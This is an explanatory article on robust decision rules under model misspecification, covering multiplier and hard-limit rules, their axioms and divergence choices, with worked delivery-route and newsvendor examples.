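# Robust decision rules for AI systems under distribution shift and adversarial inputs

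## What a robust decision rule is

A robust decision rule is a way of choosing an action when the probabilities it relies on may be wrong. The decision-maker starts with one probability model, imagines an adversary who can replace it with a less favourable one, and picks the action that does best against that adversary. Control engineers and economists developed rules of this kind, and machine-learning researchers now use similar ones to train systems that will face unfamiliar data or deliberate attacks.

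A system that routes delivery vans each morning can send them over a mountain pass or through a valley. The pass is faster unless snow closes the road, while the valley route takes longer but rarely fails. A statistical model built from records of past winters uses the day's weather forecast to estimate the probability that the pass will close. The pass is the better choice on average only when that probability is below a break-even point. Near that point, the decision depends entirely on an estimate that is based on limited records and may well be wrong.

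The ordinary rule, expected utility maximisation, does not account for this worry. For each action, the system multiplies the value (or "utility") of every possible result by its probability, adds up the products, and takes the action with the largest total. One model supplies all the probabilities, and the rule gives a closure probability based on three winters of records the same weight as an identical figure based on fifty.

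### Why one model is not enough

Choosing the action with the highest estimated value keeps a model's errors from cancelling out, because an action whose value the model overstates is more likely to be chosen. Suppose three options are each worth zero, and an analyst estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three, which the analyst acts on, averages about 0.85. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that the resulting disappointment can be substantial even when the estimates are unbiased. In the case of the vans, the system will be too likely to choose the pass on just those mornings when the model understates the risk of snow.

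The error can grow when a model has to judge actions unlike those in its data. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities so as to raise employment, and built the simulation so that no assignment could beat a random one. They then applied a standard method from the literature, which chooses assignments with a predictive model and also uses a predictive model to estimate the benefit. The method reported gains of around 60 per cent where the true gain was zero. Their theoretical examples show that false gains can survive an accurate model, randomised historical data and separate samples for choosing and evaluating. One cause is regularisation, the practice of pulling a model's estimates towards zero where data are thin. The bias this creates is small on the historical data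 and can become large on the cases that a new policy brings about, so a new policy can produce its own shift in the data. (None of this proves that real refugee matching achieves nothing. As Bastani and colleagues report, one of the teams they criticised has since established gains with a method that needs no predictive model of outcomes.)

Smith and Winkler's remedy was to correct the estimates with Bayesian methods. The correction is only as good as the prior, which is the probability distribution over the unknown quantities that the analyst sets before seeing the data. Robust rules are for a decision maker who does not trust any single prior or model enough to depend on it.

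### Three rules side by side

The *reference model* is the probability model the decision maker trusts most, here the closure model from past winters. It is also called the approximating, baseline or nominal model. A *deviation* is the gap between the reference model and an alternative. It is usually measured by relative entropy, which compares the probabilities the two models assign, or by Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one model into the other. An imagined adversary chooses the alternative, and without some restraint could choose one in which disaster is certain. A *penalty parameter*, θ, sets how heavily each unit of deviation counts against the adversary, so a larger θ expresses less worry about the reference model being wrong. A *radius*, η, instead sets a hard limit on deviation, and the models within that limit form the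 *ambiguity set*. The *worst-case model* is the alternative that is most harmful to a given action, subject to the penalty or limit in use.

With these terms, the rules differ only in how they score an action:

1. Expected utility: the average utility of the action under the reference model.
2. Worst case over a set: the lowest average utility that any model in the ambiguity set gives the action.
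3. Worst case with a penalty: the lowest value, across all alternative models, of the action's average utility plus θ times the size of the deviation. The adversary wants this sum to be low, so the added charge makes distant models unattractive.

In each case the decision maker then takes the action with the highest score.

The idea of judging a decision by its worst case over a set goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who recommended it in 1950 for problems where no prior exists or the experimenter does not know it. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) gave it a foundation in the theory of choice, starting from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls. Urn B holds 100 balls, black or red in unknown proportion. Many people prefer to bet on A than on B, whichever colour wins. No single probability for urn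 B fits that pattern, because black and red would each need a probability below one half, and the two must add up to one. The pattern does fit someone who uses a set of probabilities, such as every share of red in B from 40 to 60 per cent, and scores each bet by its worst case. They would give either bet on B a 40 per cent chance of winning and either bet on A a 50 per cent chance.

In the published version (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person's choices follow this rule exactly when they satisfy a short list of conditions. Most of the conditions are standard, but two are unusual. The first is that mixing both options with the same sure thing never reverses a preference between them. The second, uncertainty aversion, is that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either, because the mixture hedges. The theorem shows that some set of priors underlies the choices,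 but not which models a builder should put in that set.

Robust control generates the alternative models from a reference model. In *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, Hansen and Sargent (2001) set up a game in which a maximising player chooses a policy and a minimising player chooses a model, with a penalty of θ times the model's relative entropy from the reference model. When θ is infinite, the minimising player keeps the reference model, and the rule reduces to ordinary control. As θ approaches zero, the penalty vanishes, and a policy's robust score falls to the worst result possible under the reference model. For values in between, the policy's average utility under any alternative model is at least its robust score minus θ times that model's relative entropy, so the guarantee weakens gradually as the alternative moves further from the reference model.

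Penalizing an adversary's deviation is closely related to setting a hard limit on it. *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2002) proved that for any radius, some penalty parameter leads to the same decision. The converse needs an extra condition, roughly that it makes no difference which of the two players moves first. The two versions still rank actions differently in general. If everything at stake doubles, an adversary who faces a fixed penalty per unit of deviation will deviate further, because each unit now does twice the harm, while an adversary already at a hard limit cannot. The penalty version is usually easier to compute when decisions follow one another in time, which partly explains its popularity.

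Neither version requires anyone to believe the worst-case model. For the pass, the worst-case chance of snow is higher than the reference figure. For the valley, it hardly matters, since snow does little harm there. The adversary's model therefore depends on the action being evaluated, which a genuine weather forecast would not. The book chapter *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* treats worst-case probabilities as a device for implementing robustness that is worth examining in its own right, and warns against reading them as confident beliefs.

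A robust rule gives up some performance when the reference model is right. Hansen and Sargent illustrated this with a small model of monetary policy, in which a central bank sets interest rates to keep inflation and output steady. They computed one policy with no allowance for error and two with increasing amounts of it, then scored all three against increasingly severe worst-case models. The policy with no allowance did best when the model was correct, but the other two overtook it as the model's errors grew. The rule doesn't determine how much ordinary performance to give up, so its designer has to judge how wrong the model is likely to be.

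### What can change

In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023), Hansen and Sargent distinguish doubt about how much weight each candidate model deserves from doubt about the candidates themselves. A routing company with two models of road closures might not know which to favour. Both models might also overlook a change in how the road authority works, and reweighting them would not fix that.

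*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it meets in use. For systems that learn from data, it is usually classified by what changes. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome holds. A harsh winter brings more snowy forecasts, for example, but the pass closes after a snowy forecast as often as before. In *concept shift*, the relation changes. If the road authority starts closing the pass at lighter snowfall, the same forecast means a higher risk of closure. With *changed dynamics*, the way one day leads to the next changes, as when a closure leaves a backlog that takes three days to clear and the model expects one. Economists write of distrusting the "transition laws", and *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, by Hansen and Sargent, presents robust control as a tool for assessing decisions under this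 distrust.

*Adversarial inputs*, by contrast, come from a real opponent. If somebody tampers with the forecast feed so that a snowy morning looks clear, the closure model may send the vans into a snowdrift even if it is perfectly accurate about real weather. The standard case in machine learning is the adversarial example, which *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes as a perturbation of an existing data point, designed to mislead a model into a wrong prediction.

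A worst-case rule can address any of these dangers if the limits on what the adversary may change suit the danger. The builder sets those limits, then optimises against the worst choice the adversary can make within them. For covariate shift, the set of models should contain different mixtures of snowy and clear mornings, with the closure rate for each kind of forecast held fixed. A system that is robust over that set has no protection against the road authority's new policy, because every model in the set assumes the old one. For concept shift, the set should hold the mixture of forecasts fixed and let the closure rates vary. For changed dynamics, the adversary must be able to alter the transitions from day to day, so that small errors can build up over a week. For tampering, the set must include slightly altered forecasts, some of which never occurred in the records. A limit on relative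 entropy excludes those forecasts, because relative entropy is infinite for any model that gives positive probability to something to which the reference model gives zero probability.

One very large set that included everything would make the routing system safe against all four dangers, but the system would probably never use the pass again. Kuhn and colleagues trace much of their field's development to this problem. In their account, rules that consider only the worst value of each unknown quantity, with no probabilities, can be too conservative for practical use, and researchers responded by turning to sets of probability distributions. Even these sets can be too large. One that contains every distribution with a given mean and variance still includes many that ample historical data would rule out.

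### Where the idea comes from

In economics, the idea goes back to Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where probabilities are available, from uncertainty, a worse kind of ignorance. Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms seemed to remove the distinction, since anyone who obeys them acts as if they had a single probability distribution. Ellsberg's 1961 urn examples revived it. Control engineers came to the same concern through practice. By Hansen and Sargent's account, they assumed a correct model until about 1975, then found that some of their policies performed much worse than they should have and began to design for a family of models close to the one they had. Hansen and Sargent brought these methods into economics, and their penalty rule prompted decision theorists to look for axioms behind it. In the 2023 article, Hansen and Sargent argue that the axioms capture doubt about priors but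 not the doubt about models that had motivated the rule.

Operations research has its own history of robust decision rules, which Kuhn and colleagues date from Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In 1973 Allen Soyster proposed optimising against the worst parameter values, but the idea received little attention until the late 1990s. In 2013 Aharon Ben-Tal and others introduced ambiguity sets that contain every distribution within an adjustable radius of a reference distribution, typically the historical data. Choosing the decision with the smallest worst-case expected loss over an ambiguity set is now called distributionally robust optimisation. Machine learning researchers use it for training on shifted data, and it is closely related to adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs deliberately altered to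 make it fail.

### Whose deviation carries the penalty

Machine learning also often uses a penalty that looks much the same mathematically but serves a different purpose. Bastani and colleagues mention methods that penalize a learned policy for moving away from the historical one, as measured by relative entropy or Wasserstein distance. This penalty applies to the agent's own behaviour, and there is no imagined adversary. It keeps the agent close to a *reference policy*, which is a way of acting, whereas a robust rule uses a reference model of the world.

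In the routing case, the reference policy would be whatever human dispatchers used to do. A system penalised for departing from it will mostly repeat their choices and stay in situations that the records cover, which limits the damage from an over-optimistic model. The penalty gives little protection if conditions change. If the dispatchers favoured the pass and closures have since become more common, the penalty pushes the system back towards the pass, while a rule based on an imagined adversary would tend to move the vans to the valley sooner. Raising θ increases the penalty on the adversary's moves and returns the system to ordinary expected utility, whereas raising the weight on the agent's own departures, which the literature on language models calls the KL coefficient or β, keeps the system closer to its old behaviour.

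## Working out a decision with the multiplier rule

The multiplier rule is the penalty version of a robust decision rule, with relative entropy as the measure of deviation. Applied directly, it requires a search through every possible probability model for each action. A short formula replaces this search, and in the delivery van example it can be worked out on a pocket calculator.

Let s be a state of the world, such as snow or no snow on the pass. The reference model gives that state probability q(s), an alternative model gives it p(s), and the action yields utility u(s) there. The relative entropy of p from q, written KL(p‖q) after Kullback and Leibler, is the average under p of the log ratio of the two probabilities:

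KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log[p(s) / q(s)]

The logarithm is the natural one. Relative entropy is zero when the two models agree and positive when they differ. If E_p[u] is the average utility of the action under p, the score of the action is

V = min over p of { E_p[u] + θ KL(p‖q) }

### From a search to a formula

The minimum has a closed form:

V = −θ log E_q[exp(−u/θ)]

The proof needs no calculus. Multiply each reference probability by exp(−u(s)/θ), which is large where utility is low, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. This gives a new model, w:

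w(s) = q(s) exp(−u(s)/θ) / Z, where Z = E_q[exp(−u/θ)]

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives u(s) = θ log[q(s)/w(s)] − θ log Z. Now average this over any model p that the adversary might choose, and add the penalty θ KL(p‖q). The terms in q cancel, which leaves

E_p[u] + θ KL(p‖q) = θ KL(p‖w) − θ log Z

Only KL(p‖w) depends on the adversary's choice of p. It is zero when p equals w and positive otherwise, so the worst-case model is w and the score is −θ log Z.

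The worst-case model therefore keeps every outcome that the reference model allows but shifts probability towards the bad ones, by a factor that grows exponentially as utility falls. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* uses the engineer James Bucklew's name for this, a statistical version of Murphy's law. The score is always finite when utilities are bounded. If losses have no limit, the average of exp(−u/θ) can be infinite when θ is small. The score is then minus infinity, and the rule can't rank actions that share this problem.

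### Fast or cautious

Suppose the probability of disruption, estimated from the records, is 0.1. The fast plan, over the pass, is worth 10 on a normal day and −20 on a disrupted one. The cautious plan, through the valley, is worth 6 on a normal day and 4 on a disrupted one. Expected utility is 7 for the fast plan and 5.8 for the cautious plan, so a system that relies on its records chooses the fast plan.

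With θ at 50, exp(−10/50) is 0.819 and exp(20/50) is 1.492 for the fast plan. Their average, weighted 0.9 and 0.1, is 0.886. The logarithm of that is −0.121, and multiplying by −50 gives a score of 6.05. The same steps give the cautious plan 5.80, so the system still takes the pass. At θ = 20, the fast plan's score drops to 4.03 and the cautious plan's only to 5.79, so the system sends the vans through the valley. The choice changes near θ = 41.

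| θ | Score of fast | Score of cautious | Disruption in the worst-case model for fast | Disruption in the worst-case model for cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 7.00 | 5.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 6.05 | 5.80 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 41 | 5.80 | 5.80 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 4.03 | 5.79 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 5 | −8.60 | 5.76 | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| 1 | −17.70 | 5.51 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

With only two outcomes, the adversary sets the worst-case probabilities by multiplying the reference odds of the bad outcome by exp(gap/θ), where the gap is the utility of the good outcome minus that of the bad one. The reference odds of disruption are 1 to 9. The fast plan has a gap of 30, so at θ = 20 the adversary multiplies those odds by about 4.5, to roughly 1 to 2. The cautious plan has a gap of 2, so the factor is only about 1.1.

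If the true probability of disruption is p, the fast plan averages 10 − 30p a day and the cautious plan, which takes the valley, averages 6 − 2p. The cautious plan is better when p exceeds 1/7, or about 0.143. The true rate could be that high even if the records give 0.1, because 10 closures in 100 days is weak evidence against a rate of 15 per cent. Compared with the fast plan, taking the valley loses an average of 1.2 a day if p is 0.1 and gains 5.3 if p is 0.33.

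The valley becomes better on average at the break-even probability of 1/7, but the rule doesn't switch to it until 0.19. The rule switches later because the fast plan's score includes the adversary's penalty, about 1.4 at the switch, and the adversary must do enough damage to outweigh that penalty before the fast plan scores lower than the valley.

The guarantee that comes with the score can also be loose. A disruption probability of 0.33 has a relative entropy of 0.20, so at θ = 20 the cautious plan's guaranteed average is 5.79 − 20 × 0.20 = 1.79, but its actual average would be 5.34.

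When θ is large, the score is close to something more familiar. Replace exp(−u/θ) by 1 − u/θ + u²/(2θ²), take the logarithm and keep terms of the same order, and the result is

V ≈ E_q[u] − Var_q(u)/(2θ)

This is the expected utility minus a penalty for variance, and the penalty disappears as θ goes to infinity. The variance is 81 for the fast plan and 0.36 for the cautious plan, which explains why doubt about the same probability lowers the value of the fast plan much more. In continuous time, where shocks arrive as a stream of tiny normally distributed movements, the variance penalty is exact. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, subtract 1/(2θ) times the local variance of future value from the ordinary equation for the best policy.

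The shortcut overstates the value of a plan with a small chance of a large loss. It values the fast plan at 6.19 when θ = 50 and 4.98 when θ = 20, while the exact values are 6.05 and 4.03. It also puts the switch between plans near θ = 34, so a builder who used it with θ = 38 would send the vans over the pass when the exact rule favours the valley. The error comes mostly from omitting the next term in the expansion, which depends on how skewed the outcomes are, because variance doesn't distinguish a small chance of a large loss from a small chance of a large gain.

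As θ falls towards zero, so does the adversary's penalty for forcing the worst outcome that q allows. A model in which disruption is certain has a relative entropy of log 10, about 2.3, so the adversary can always force the result of −20 for a penalty of 2.3θ. At θ = 20 the penalty is 46, which is too large to be worthwhile. At θ = 1 it is 2.3, and the fast plan scores −17.70. The score never falls below −20, however small θ becomes, because the adversary cannot use outcomes that q rules out.

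### A price on deviation or a limit on it

Under a hard limit, the adversary minimises E_p[u] while keeping KL(p‖q) no larger than η. The standard method is to add a penalty of θ per unit of relative entropy and adjust θ until the adversary's choice of p is exactly at the limit. This θ is a Lagrange multiplier, which gives the multiplier rule its name.

For the fast plan at θ = 20, the worst-case model has a relative entropy of about 0.20. An adversary with a radius of 0.20 and no penalty to pay would therefore choose the same model, with disruption at 0.33. The scores differ because the penalty no longer counts: 4.03 less 20 × 0.20 leaves 0.03, which is the average utility of the fast plan when disruption has that probability. Hansen and colleagues state the general relation as a pair of formulas. If V(θ) is the score with a penalty and K(η) the score with a limit, then

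K(η) = max over θ of { V(θ) − θη }
V(θ) = min over η of { K(η) + θη }

Someone who wants the hard-limit answer can find it by trial and error, using a procedure from Hansen and Sargent's slides, *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences* (2016). They can fix a θ, solve the penalty problem, and compare the relative entropy of the worst-case model with η, then try another θ if the two differ. Hansen and Sargent say the hard-limit problem is the one that really interests them and the penalty problem is a useful step towards it. They argue that the radius η is linked to how well statistical tests can tell two models apart, whereas nobody can interpret a value of θ without knowing the utilities and the reference model it goes with.

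The value of θ that matches a given radius depends on the action. Hansen and Sargent (2001) make this point about consumption plans in *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?*. A radius of 0.20 corresponds to θ = 20 for the fast plan but θ = 1.3 for the cautious plan, where the adversary has so little to gain that it would deviate that far only if the penalty θ were very small. No single θ reproduces the hard limit for both plans, so the two rules can rank them in opposite orders.

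At θ = 50, the penalty rule and the hard limit choose different plans. Under the penalty rule, the fast plan scores 6.05 and the cautious plan 5.80. The worst-case model for the fast plan has a disruption probability of 0.17 and a relative entropy of 0.022. If 0.022 is instead used as a hard limit, the adversary can raise the probability of disruption to 0.17 against either plan without penalty. The fast plan then scores 4.95 and the cautious plan 5.66. In this example, the cautious plan scores higher under the hard limit once the ambiguity set extends past the break-even disruption probability of 1/7, which it reaches at a radius of 0.009.

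This reversal is compatible with the earlier theorem that, for any radius, some penalty parameter θ reproduces the decision. The builder has to match θ at the action that is best under the radius limit. With a radius of 0.022, that action is the cautious plan, for which the matching θ is 3.3, and the penalty rule with θ = 3.3 also chooses it. Matching θ at the fast plan instead gives the wrong decision.

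### The axioms behind the rule

A convenient formula can still lead to choices that nobody would defend. To check for this, decision theorists list conditions on choices that are together equivalent to the formula, so that a person can accept or reject each one.

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, gave axioms for a broad family that contains the multiplier rule. They call its members variational preferences, and each scores an action by

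V = min over p of { E_p[u] + c(p) }

The function u expresses the person's attitude to risk, and c(p) is the adversary's penalty for choosing the model p. The function c can be any convex function that has a minimum of zero and meets a technical continuity condition. If c is θ times relative entropy, the formula is the multiplier rule. If c is zero inside a set of models and infinite outside it, the formula is the worst case over that set, which reduces to expected utility when the set contains only q.

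Gilboa and Schmeidler had already used most of the conditions, including uncertainty aversion. The standard ones are that the person can rank all actions consistently, that small changes in an action do not cause sudden jumps in its ranking, and that an action that does at least as well in every state is at least as good. The two sets of conditions differ on mixtures with a sure thing. Suppose that after the vans leave, a weighted coin decides whether the choice of route counts, and if it doesn't, the company receives a fixed payment. Gilboa and Schmeidler require that neither the size of the payment nor the weight of the coin affect the choice between pass and valley. Maccheroni and colleagues require only that the size of the payment not affect the choice while the weight stays the same.

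Under the multiplier rule, the system's choice can depend on how likely that choice is to count. At θ = 20, the system takes the valley if its choice is certain to count. If the choice has only a 40 per cent chance of counting, every difference in utility shrinks to 40 per cent of its size. This has the same effect as raising θ to 50, so the system takes the pass. Under a hard limit, it would take the valley in both cases.

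One can defend this by arguing that doubt about a model should matter more when more depends on it. An awkward consequence is that the system takes the valley if the coin lands before the vans leave and the choice counts, but takes the pass if the coin has yet to be tossed, even though the toss gives no information about the snow. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to prefer the hard limit.

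Variational preferences place few restrictions on c, but there is a reason beyond convenience to choose relative entropy. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, showed that adding Savage's sure-thing principle singles it out, provided that there are at least three separate events the person takes seriously. Under this principle, if two actions give the same result whenever some event occurs, changing that shared result cannot change how the two are ranked. For example, if the depot closes on public holidays whichever route the system picks, how bad the closure is should not affect the choice of route.

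The condition makes no mention of entropy, which emerges from its combination with the others. The sure-thing principle, together with the other axioms, implies that the person scores an action by averaging some transformed utility, φ(u), under a single model q. The weaker condition on mixtures implies that adding the same amount to every utility never changes a ranking. Only two kinds of function φ satisfy both requirements: a straight line, which is expected utility, and −exp(−u/θ). By the closed form, ranking actions by the average of −exp(−u/θ) is the same as ranking them with a penalty of θ times relative entropy. A builder who stays within the variational family but measures deviation in some other way, by Wasserstein distance for instance, therefore has to give up the sure-thing principle. (The 2006 theorem itself now has a shorter proof, which Ball (2023), in *Simple Proofs of the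 Variational and Multiple Priors Representations*, built on a single standard result about linear functions.)

Strzalecki's theorem also implies that someone's choices determine q completely, and determine θ once there is a scale for utility. If the company starts to record utility in half-units, so that every figure doubles, θ has to double as well or the decisions will change.

What the axioms mean in practice depends on what counts as a state. Hansen and Sargent's complaint that the axioms express doubt about priors assumes that each state is a candidate model. A small calculation shows how much this assumption can matter. It uses two models, one with mild winters and a disruption probability of 0.05, and the other with harsh winters and a disruption probability of 0.25. Prior weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give the same overall probability of 0.1 as before, and θ stays at 20.

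If the company trusts both models and doubts only the weights, the adversary may shift weight between mild and harsh winters but cannot change the probabilities within either. The fast plan then scores 6.82 and the cautious plan 5.80. If the company trusts the weights and doubts each model, the adversary may raise the probability of disruption within each kind of winter, and the scores become 4.46 and 5.79. The preferred plan therefore changes from fast to cautious, even though the reference probabilities and θ stay the same.

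### Doubt or dislike of risk

One objection, based on the closed form, is that the imagined adversary is only another way of describing ordinary risk aversion. Ranking actions by −θ log E_q[exp(−u/θ)] gives the same order as ranking them by E_q[−exp(−u/θ)], which is ordinary expected utility under the reference model with a more sharply curved utility function in place of u. A manager who fully believed the 0.1 and simply disliked gambles would make the same choice between pass and valley, at every θ, as one following the multiplier rule.

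The objection is correct for actions whose results all depend on one source of uncertainty. Strzalecki makes the same point and traces it to 1973 work in control theory. If all of the routing system's choices depend on the snow alone, no record of them, however long, could reveal whether the system allows for errors in its model or is averse to risk.

Adding a second source of uncertainty distinguishes the multiplier rule from ordinary risk aversion. Suppose the company is offered a contract settled by spinning a wheel with ten equal sectors, nine of which pay 10 and one of which pays −20. The payoffs and probabilities are the same as the fast plan's, but the company knows the probabilities from the wheel's construction. Under the multiplier rule, the adversary can distort the weather model but not the wheel's probabilities, so the contract is worth its expected utility of 7, and the company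 prefers it to the valley, which scores 5.79. The manager who merely dislikes risk values the contract at 4.03, the same as the pass, so he prefers the valley.

The same calculation applies to Ellsberg's urns. Suppose a winning bet is worth 10, a losing bet is worth 0, and θ = 20. A bet on the urn known to hold 50 balls of each colour is then worth 5. A bet on the urn of unknown composition is worth 4.38, whichever colour the person picks, even though the reference model treats the colours as equally likely. The worst-case model lowers the probability of black to 0.38 when the bet is on black, and does the same to red when the bet is on red. Because the adversary responds to each bet separately, the rule can reproduce the pattern that no single probability could explain.

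Strzalecki uses this to measure θ. The sure amount that a person would accept in place of the known bet reveals the curvature of u, and the lower amount they would accept for the unknown bet then reveals θ. Suppose that, for a prize of 100 dollars, someone would take 50 dollars for the known bet and 45 for the unknown one. The 50 dollars is consistent with utility proportional to money, and if utility is measured in dollars, the 45 then implies a θ of about 250. This measures one person's attitude and doesn't determine what θ the builder of a routing system should use. Mixing up the two attitudes can also distort estimates from data. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2022), in *Robust Mean-Variance Approximations*, find that for a large class of preferences the usual approximation gains a second term for variability, and that omitting it can make the estimated risk term look puzzlingly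 large.

The reply holds even without roulette wheels or any other probability that everybody accepts, because Strzalecki proves a version in which both sources of uncertainty are subjective and the person is only more averse to one of them. The company might, for instance, trust its figures for van breakdowns, which rest on thousands of journeys, and distrust its figures for snow.

A program that implements the rule should therefore first average utility over the sources that the builder trusts, using their known probabilities, and only then apply exp(−u/θ) to the resulting averages. If it instead passes every random quantity through the exponential in one step, it treats the wheel and the weather alike and behaves as the risk-averse manager does.

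In another of Ellsberg's examples, whether the multiplier rule can reproduce people's preferences depends on where the builder draws the line between trusted and distrusted sources. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". If the state is the colour of the ball and the whole draw counts as one distrusted source, the rule cannot produce both preferences, because within one source it is equivalent to expected utility with a different utility curve. If the state is the unknown number of black balls and the draw from an urn of given composition counts as a trusted lottery, the rule produces both preferences, because the chances of winning on red and on "black or yellow" are known to be one third and two thirds, and the adversary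 cannot change them.

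## Choosing the reference model and the measure of deviation

The multiplier rule can guard only against outcomes that its reference model allows. A builder therefore has to choose a reference model and a measure of deviation before setting θ. Together, these determine which failures the adversary can find. A poor choice can leave out the failure the builder wants to prevent, or make the system perform worse in everyday use to protect against something that cannot happen.

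### Five mornings on the pass

Suppose the routing company has records of only five winter mornings, and its reference model gives each a probability of 0.2. Each centimetre of snow on the pass delays the vans by 5 minutes. The road authority closes the pass at 12 cm, and a closure would delay them by 240 minutes, but none of the five mornings had that much snow. The valley route delays them by 25 minutes in any weather. Delays are losses, so the adversary now tries to raise the average, and the system takes the route with the lower score. Without an adversary, the average delay on the pass is 16 minutes, so the system takes the pass.

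| Morning | Temperature (°C) | Snow (cm) | Delay (min) | Worst-case probability under relative entropy, θ = 40 | Worst-case probability under chi-squared, θ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 4 | −1 | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 5 | −4 | 10 | 50 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

Under relative entropy, the adversary multiplies each probability by exp(delay/θ) and rescales, which gives the pass a score of 20.9. *Chi-squared* divergence uses squared differences instead of logarithms:

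χ²(p‖q) = ½ Σ q(s) [p(s)/q(s) − 1]²

The adversary then changes each probability in proportion to how far that morning's delay lies from the average, and the pass scores 20.3. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) gives the closed form, which for losses is the mean plus the variance divided by 2θ. This expression is exact for chi-squared as long as θ is large enough that no probability turns negative (here, at least 16), whereas it was only an approximation for relative entropy.

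Both scores are below 25, so the vans still take the pass. A small enough θ would send them through the valley, but neither adversary can assign any probability to a closure. At most, either can put all the probability on the fifth morning, for an average delay of 50 minutes. If the company had not recorded that morning, the maximum would be 20 minutes, and no θ would make the system choose the valley.

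A Wasserstein adversary moves the recorded mornings themselves. Here, each centimetre of snow and each degree of temperature counts as one unit of distance. *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) gives the standard calculation. For each recorded point, find the new position with the highest loss after subtracting θ times the distance moved, then average the results. Moving the fifth morning from 10 cm to 12 cm of snow closes the road, which adds 190 minutes to the loss. At θ = 40 the penalty for this move is only 80, so the adversary makes it. The other four mornings are so far from 12 cm that the penalty for moving them there would exceed the added loss. The pass now scores 38, so the vans go through the valley.

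At θ = 15, the adversary moves all five mornings to 12 cm of snow, including one at 6°C, when any precipitation would have fallen as rain. It can do this because the distance between two points doesn't depend on whether the destination is possible. A builder can forbid a move by assigning it an infinite distance. Adversarial training, a Wasserstein problem of this kind, does this to keep the adversary from changing an image's correct label. But with hundreds of variables, nobody can list every impossible combination.

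Birrell and Shen study measures that let the adversary both change the probabilities of the recorded points and move the points. With a penalty of 40 minutes per unit of relative entropy and 40 per unit of distance, the adversary moves the fifth morning to 12 cm and gives it a probability of 0.92. The pass then scores 99, compared with 21 when the adversary can only change probabilities and 38 when it can only move points.

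### Losses with heavy tails

The average of exp(loss/θ) can be infinite when the reference model allows unlimited losses. Over a finite record it is always finite, because the record contains a largest loss. If the average is infinite for every θ, switching to a hard limit does not help, because the worst-case average loss is infinite for any radius above zero. *Adaptive Scenario Generation for KL-DRO Around a Learned Density Model* (Brenner and Amin, 2026) states the condition for the hard-limit version of the rule.

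Suppose accidents on the pass lead to repair bills of at least 1,000 dollars, and the probability that a bill exceeds x thousand dollars is 1/x³. The average bill is 1,500 dollars. Raising the probability of a rare event from δ to ε uses roughly ε log(ε/δ) of relative entropy, so the adversary needs only slightly more to raise an event a thousand times rarer to the same ε. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can give bills above a million dollars a probability of about 0.005, which raises the average bill to 8,700 dollars. If it instead gives half that probability to bills above a billion dollars, the average rises to 3.6 million. The adversary can always raise the average further within the same radius by shifting probability to even larger bills.

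The same change has a chi-squared divergence of about ε²/(2δ), which grows much faster as the event becomes rarer. With a chi-squared radius of 0.1, the worst-case average bill is about 1,890 dollars. The worst case stays finite whenever the losses have a finite variance under the reference model, a much weaker requirement than a finite exponential average. But a builder who uses chi-squared gives up the sure-thing principle. Relative entropy also works poorly when it is used to keep an agent near a reference policy and the errors in the agent's reward are heavy-tailed.

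### Fitting a model to a short record

To let the adversary use plausible events that aren't in the data, a builder can fit a probability model to the data and use that model as the reference. A fitted model gives some probability to snowfalls between and beyond those on record. If it captures the link between snow and frost, it gives almost none to 12 cm of snow at 6°C. The adversary can then make an unrecorded event more likely, with a penalty that depends on the event's probability under the fitted model.

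Brenner and Amin tested this on a newsvendor problem, the standard exercise in which a retailer orders stock before knowing demand. Their retailer orders five products at a cost of 1 per unit and loses 100 for each unit of demand it cannot meet. The best order depends on the top 1 per cent of each product's demand, but 85 per cent of 16-period records contain no demand that high.

They drew 300 records of each length from a known distribution and scored the resulting orders under four shifted distributions. They tuned each robust method to cost at most about 5 percentage points more than a non-robust order when the distribution did not shift. The table gives the median cost after the shift, as a percentage above the lowest achievable cost. The first figure in each pair is for records of 16 periods and the second is for records of 128.

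| Reference and measure | Higher demand for everything | Heavier-tailed shocks | Shocks to other products | Shocks that hit all products together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record, no robustness | 643 / 129 | 154 / 88 | 434 / 98 | 244 / 39 |
| Record, relative entropy | 647 / 141 | 155 / 89 | 435 / 111 | 227 / 39 |
| Record, Wasserstein | 80 / 24 | 39 / 45 | 92 / 30 | 154 / 18 |
| Fitted log-normal, relative entropy | 52 / 35 | 52 / 56 | 47 / 35 | 31 / 15 |
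| Fitted normal, relative entropy | 229 / 250 | 104 / 107 | 158 / 174 | 49 / 51 |

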